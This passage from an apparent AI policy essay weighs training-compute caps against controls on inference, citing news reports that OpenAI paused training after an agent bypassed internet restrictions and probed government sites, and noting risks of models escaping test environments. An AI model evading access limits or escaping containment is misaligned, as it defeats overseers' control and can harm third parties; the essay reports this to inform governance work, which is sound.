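OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused other training, evaluation and what it called "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

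A cap on pretraining alone would have covered none of the activities the two companies named, except any pretraining included in OpenAI's September pause. The companies defined their pauses by what the models were doing and how capable they were, not by a FLOP threshold. OpenAI also treated inference with tools as dangerous in itself, a case that Scher and colleagues said would require more invasive controls.

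Both companies stopped evaluations, among other things, which complicates the case for repeated testing. A test that draws out a model's full hacking ability can cause harm if the model escapes the test environment. A halt that relied on such tests would need secure places to run them.

The pauses are a limited model for a treaty. The companies chose the scope themselves, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. The companies paused to fix safety and security problems, whereas the purpose of a halt would be to prevent capability from growing at all.

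### Why keep a cap on training?

Epoch AI still sees advantages in measuring training compute, even though so much happens after pretraining that a government might prefer to drop training caps and regulate use instead. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance and check afterwards, and it lets regulators compare companies. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Ansari, who wants much more control of inference, still regards training thresholds as a useful first filter.

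Large runs are also easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, without deliberate concealment, facilities with about 10,000 H100s remain mostly detectable, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. At 30% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger site. The supply chain also aids detection, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory they require. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count to the companies that owned them.

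This argument is weaker for the MIRI draft's threshold, since a run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth of the compute. The 10,000-chip figure also comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Ord also argues that if developers came to rely mainly on inference during deployment, they would have less need for the enormous, power-hungry data centres that are easiest to find.

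A training cap can still make the other controls easier to manage. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring inference will become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models grow more capable. Stopping the largest training runs would slow that growth and give governments more time to develop inference controls. The amount of time gained depends on how fast people improve the models that remain.
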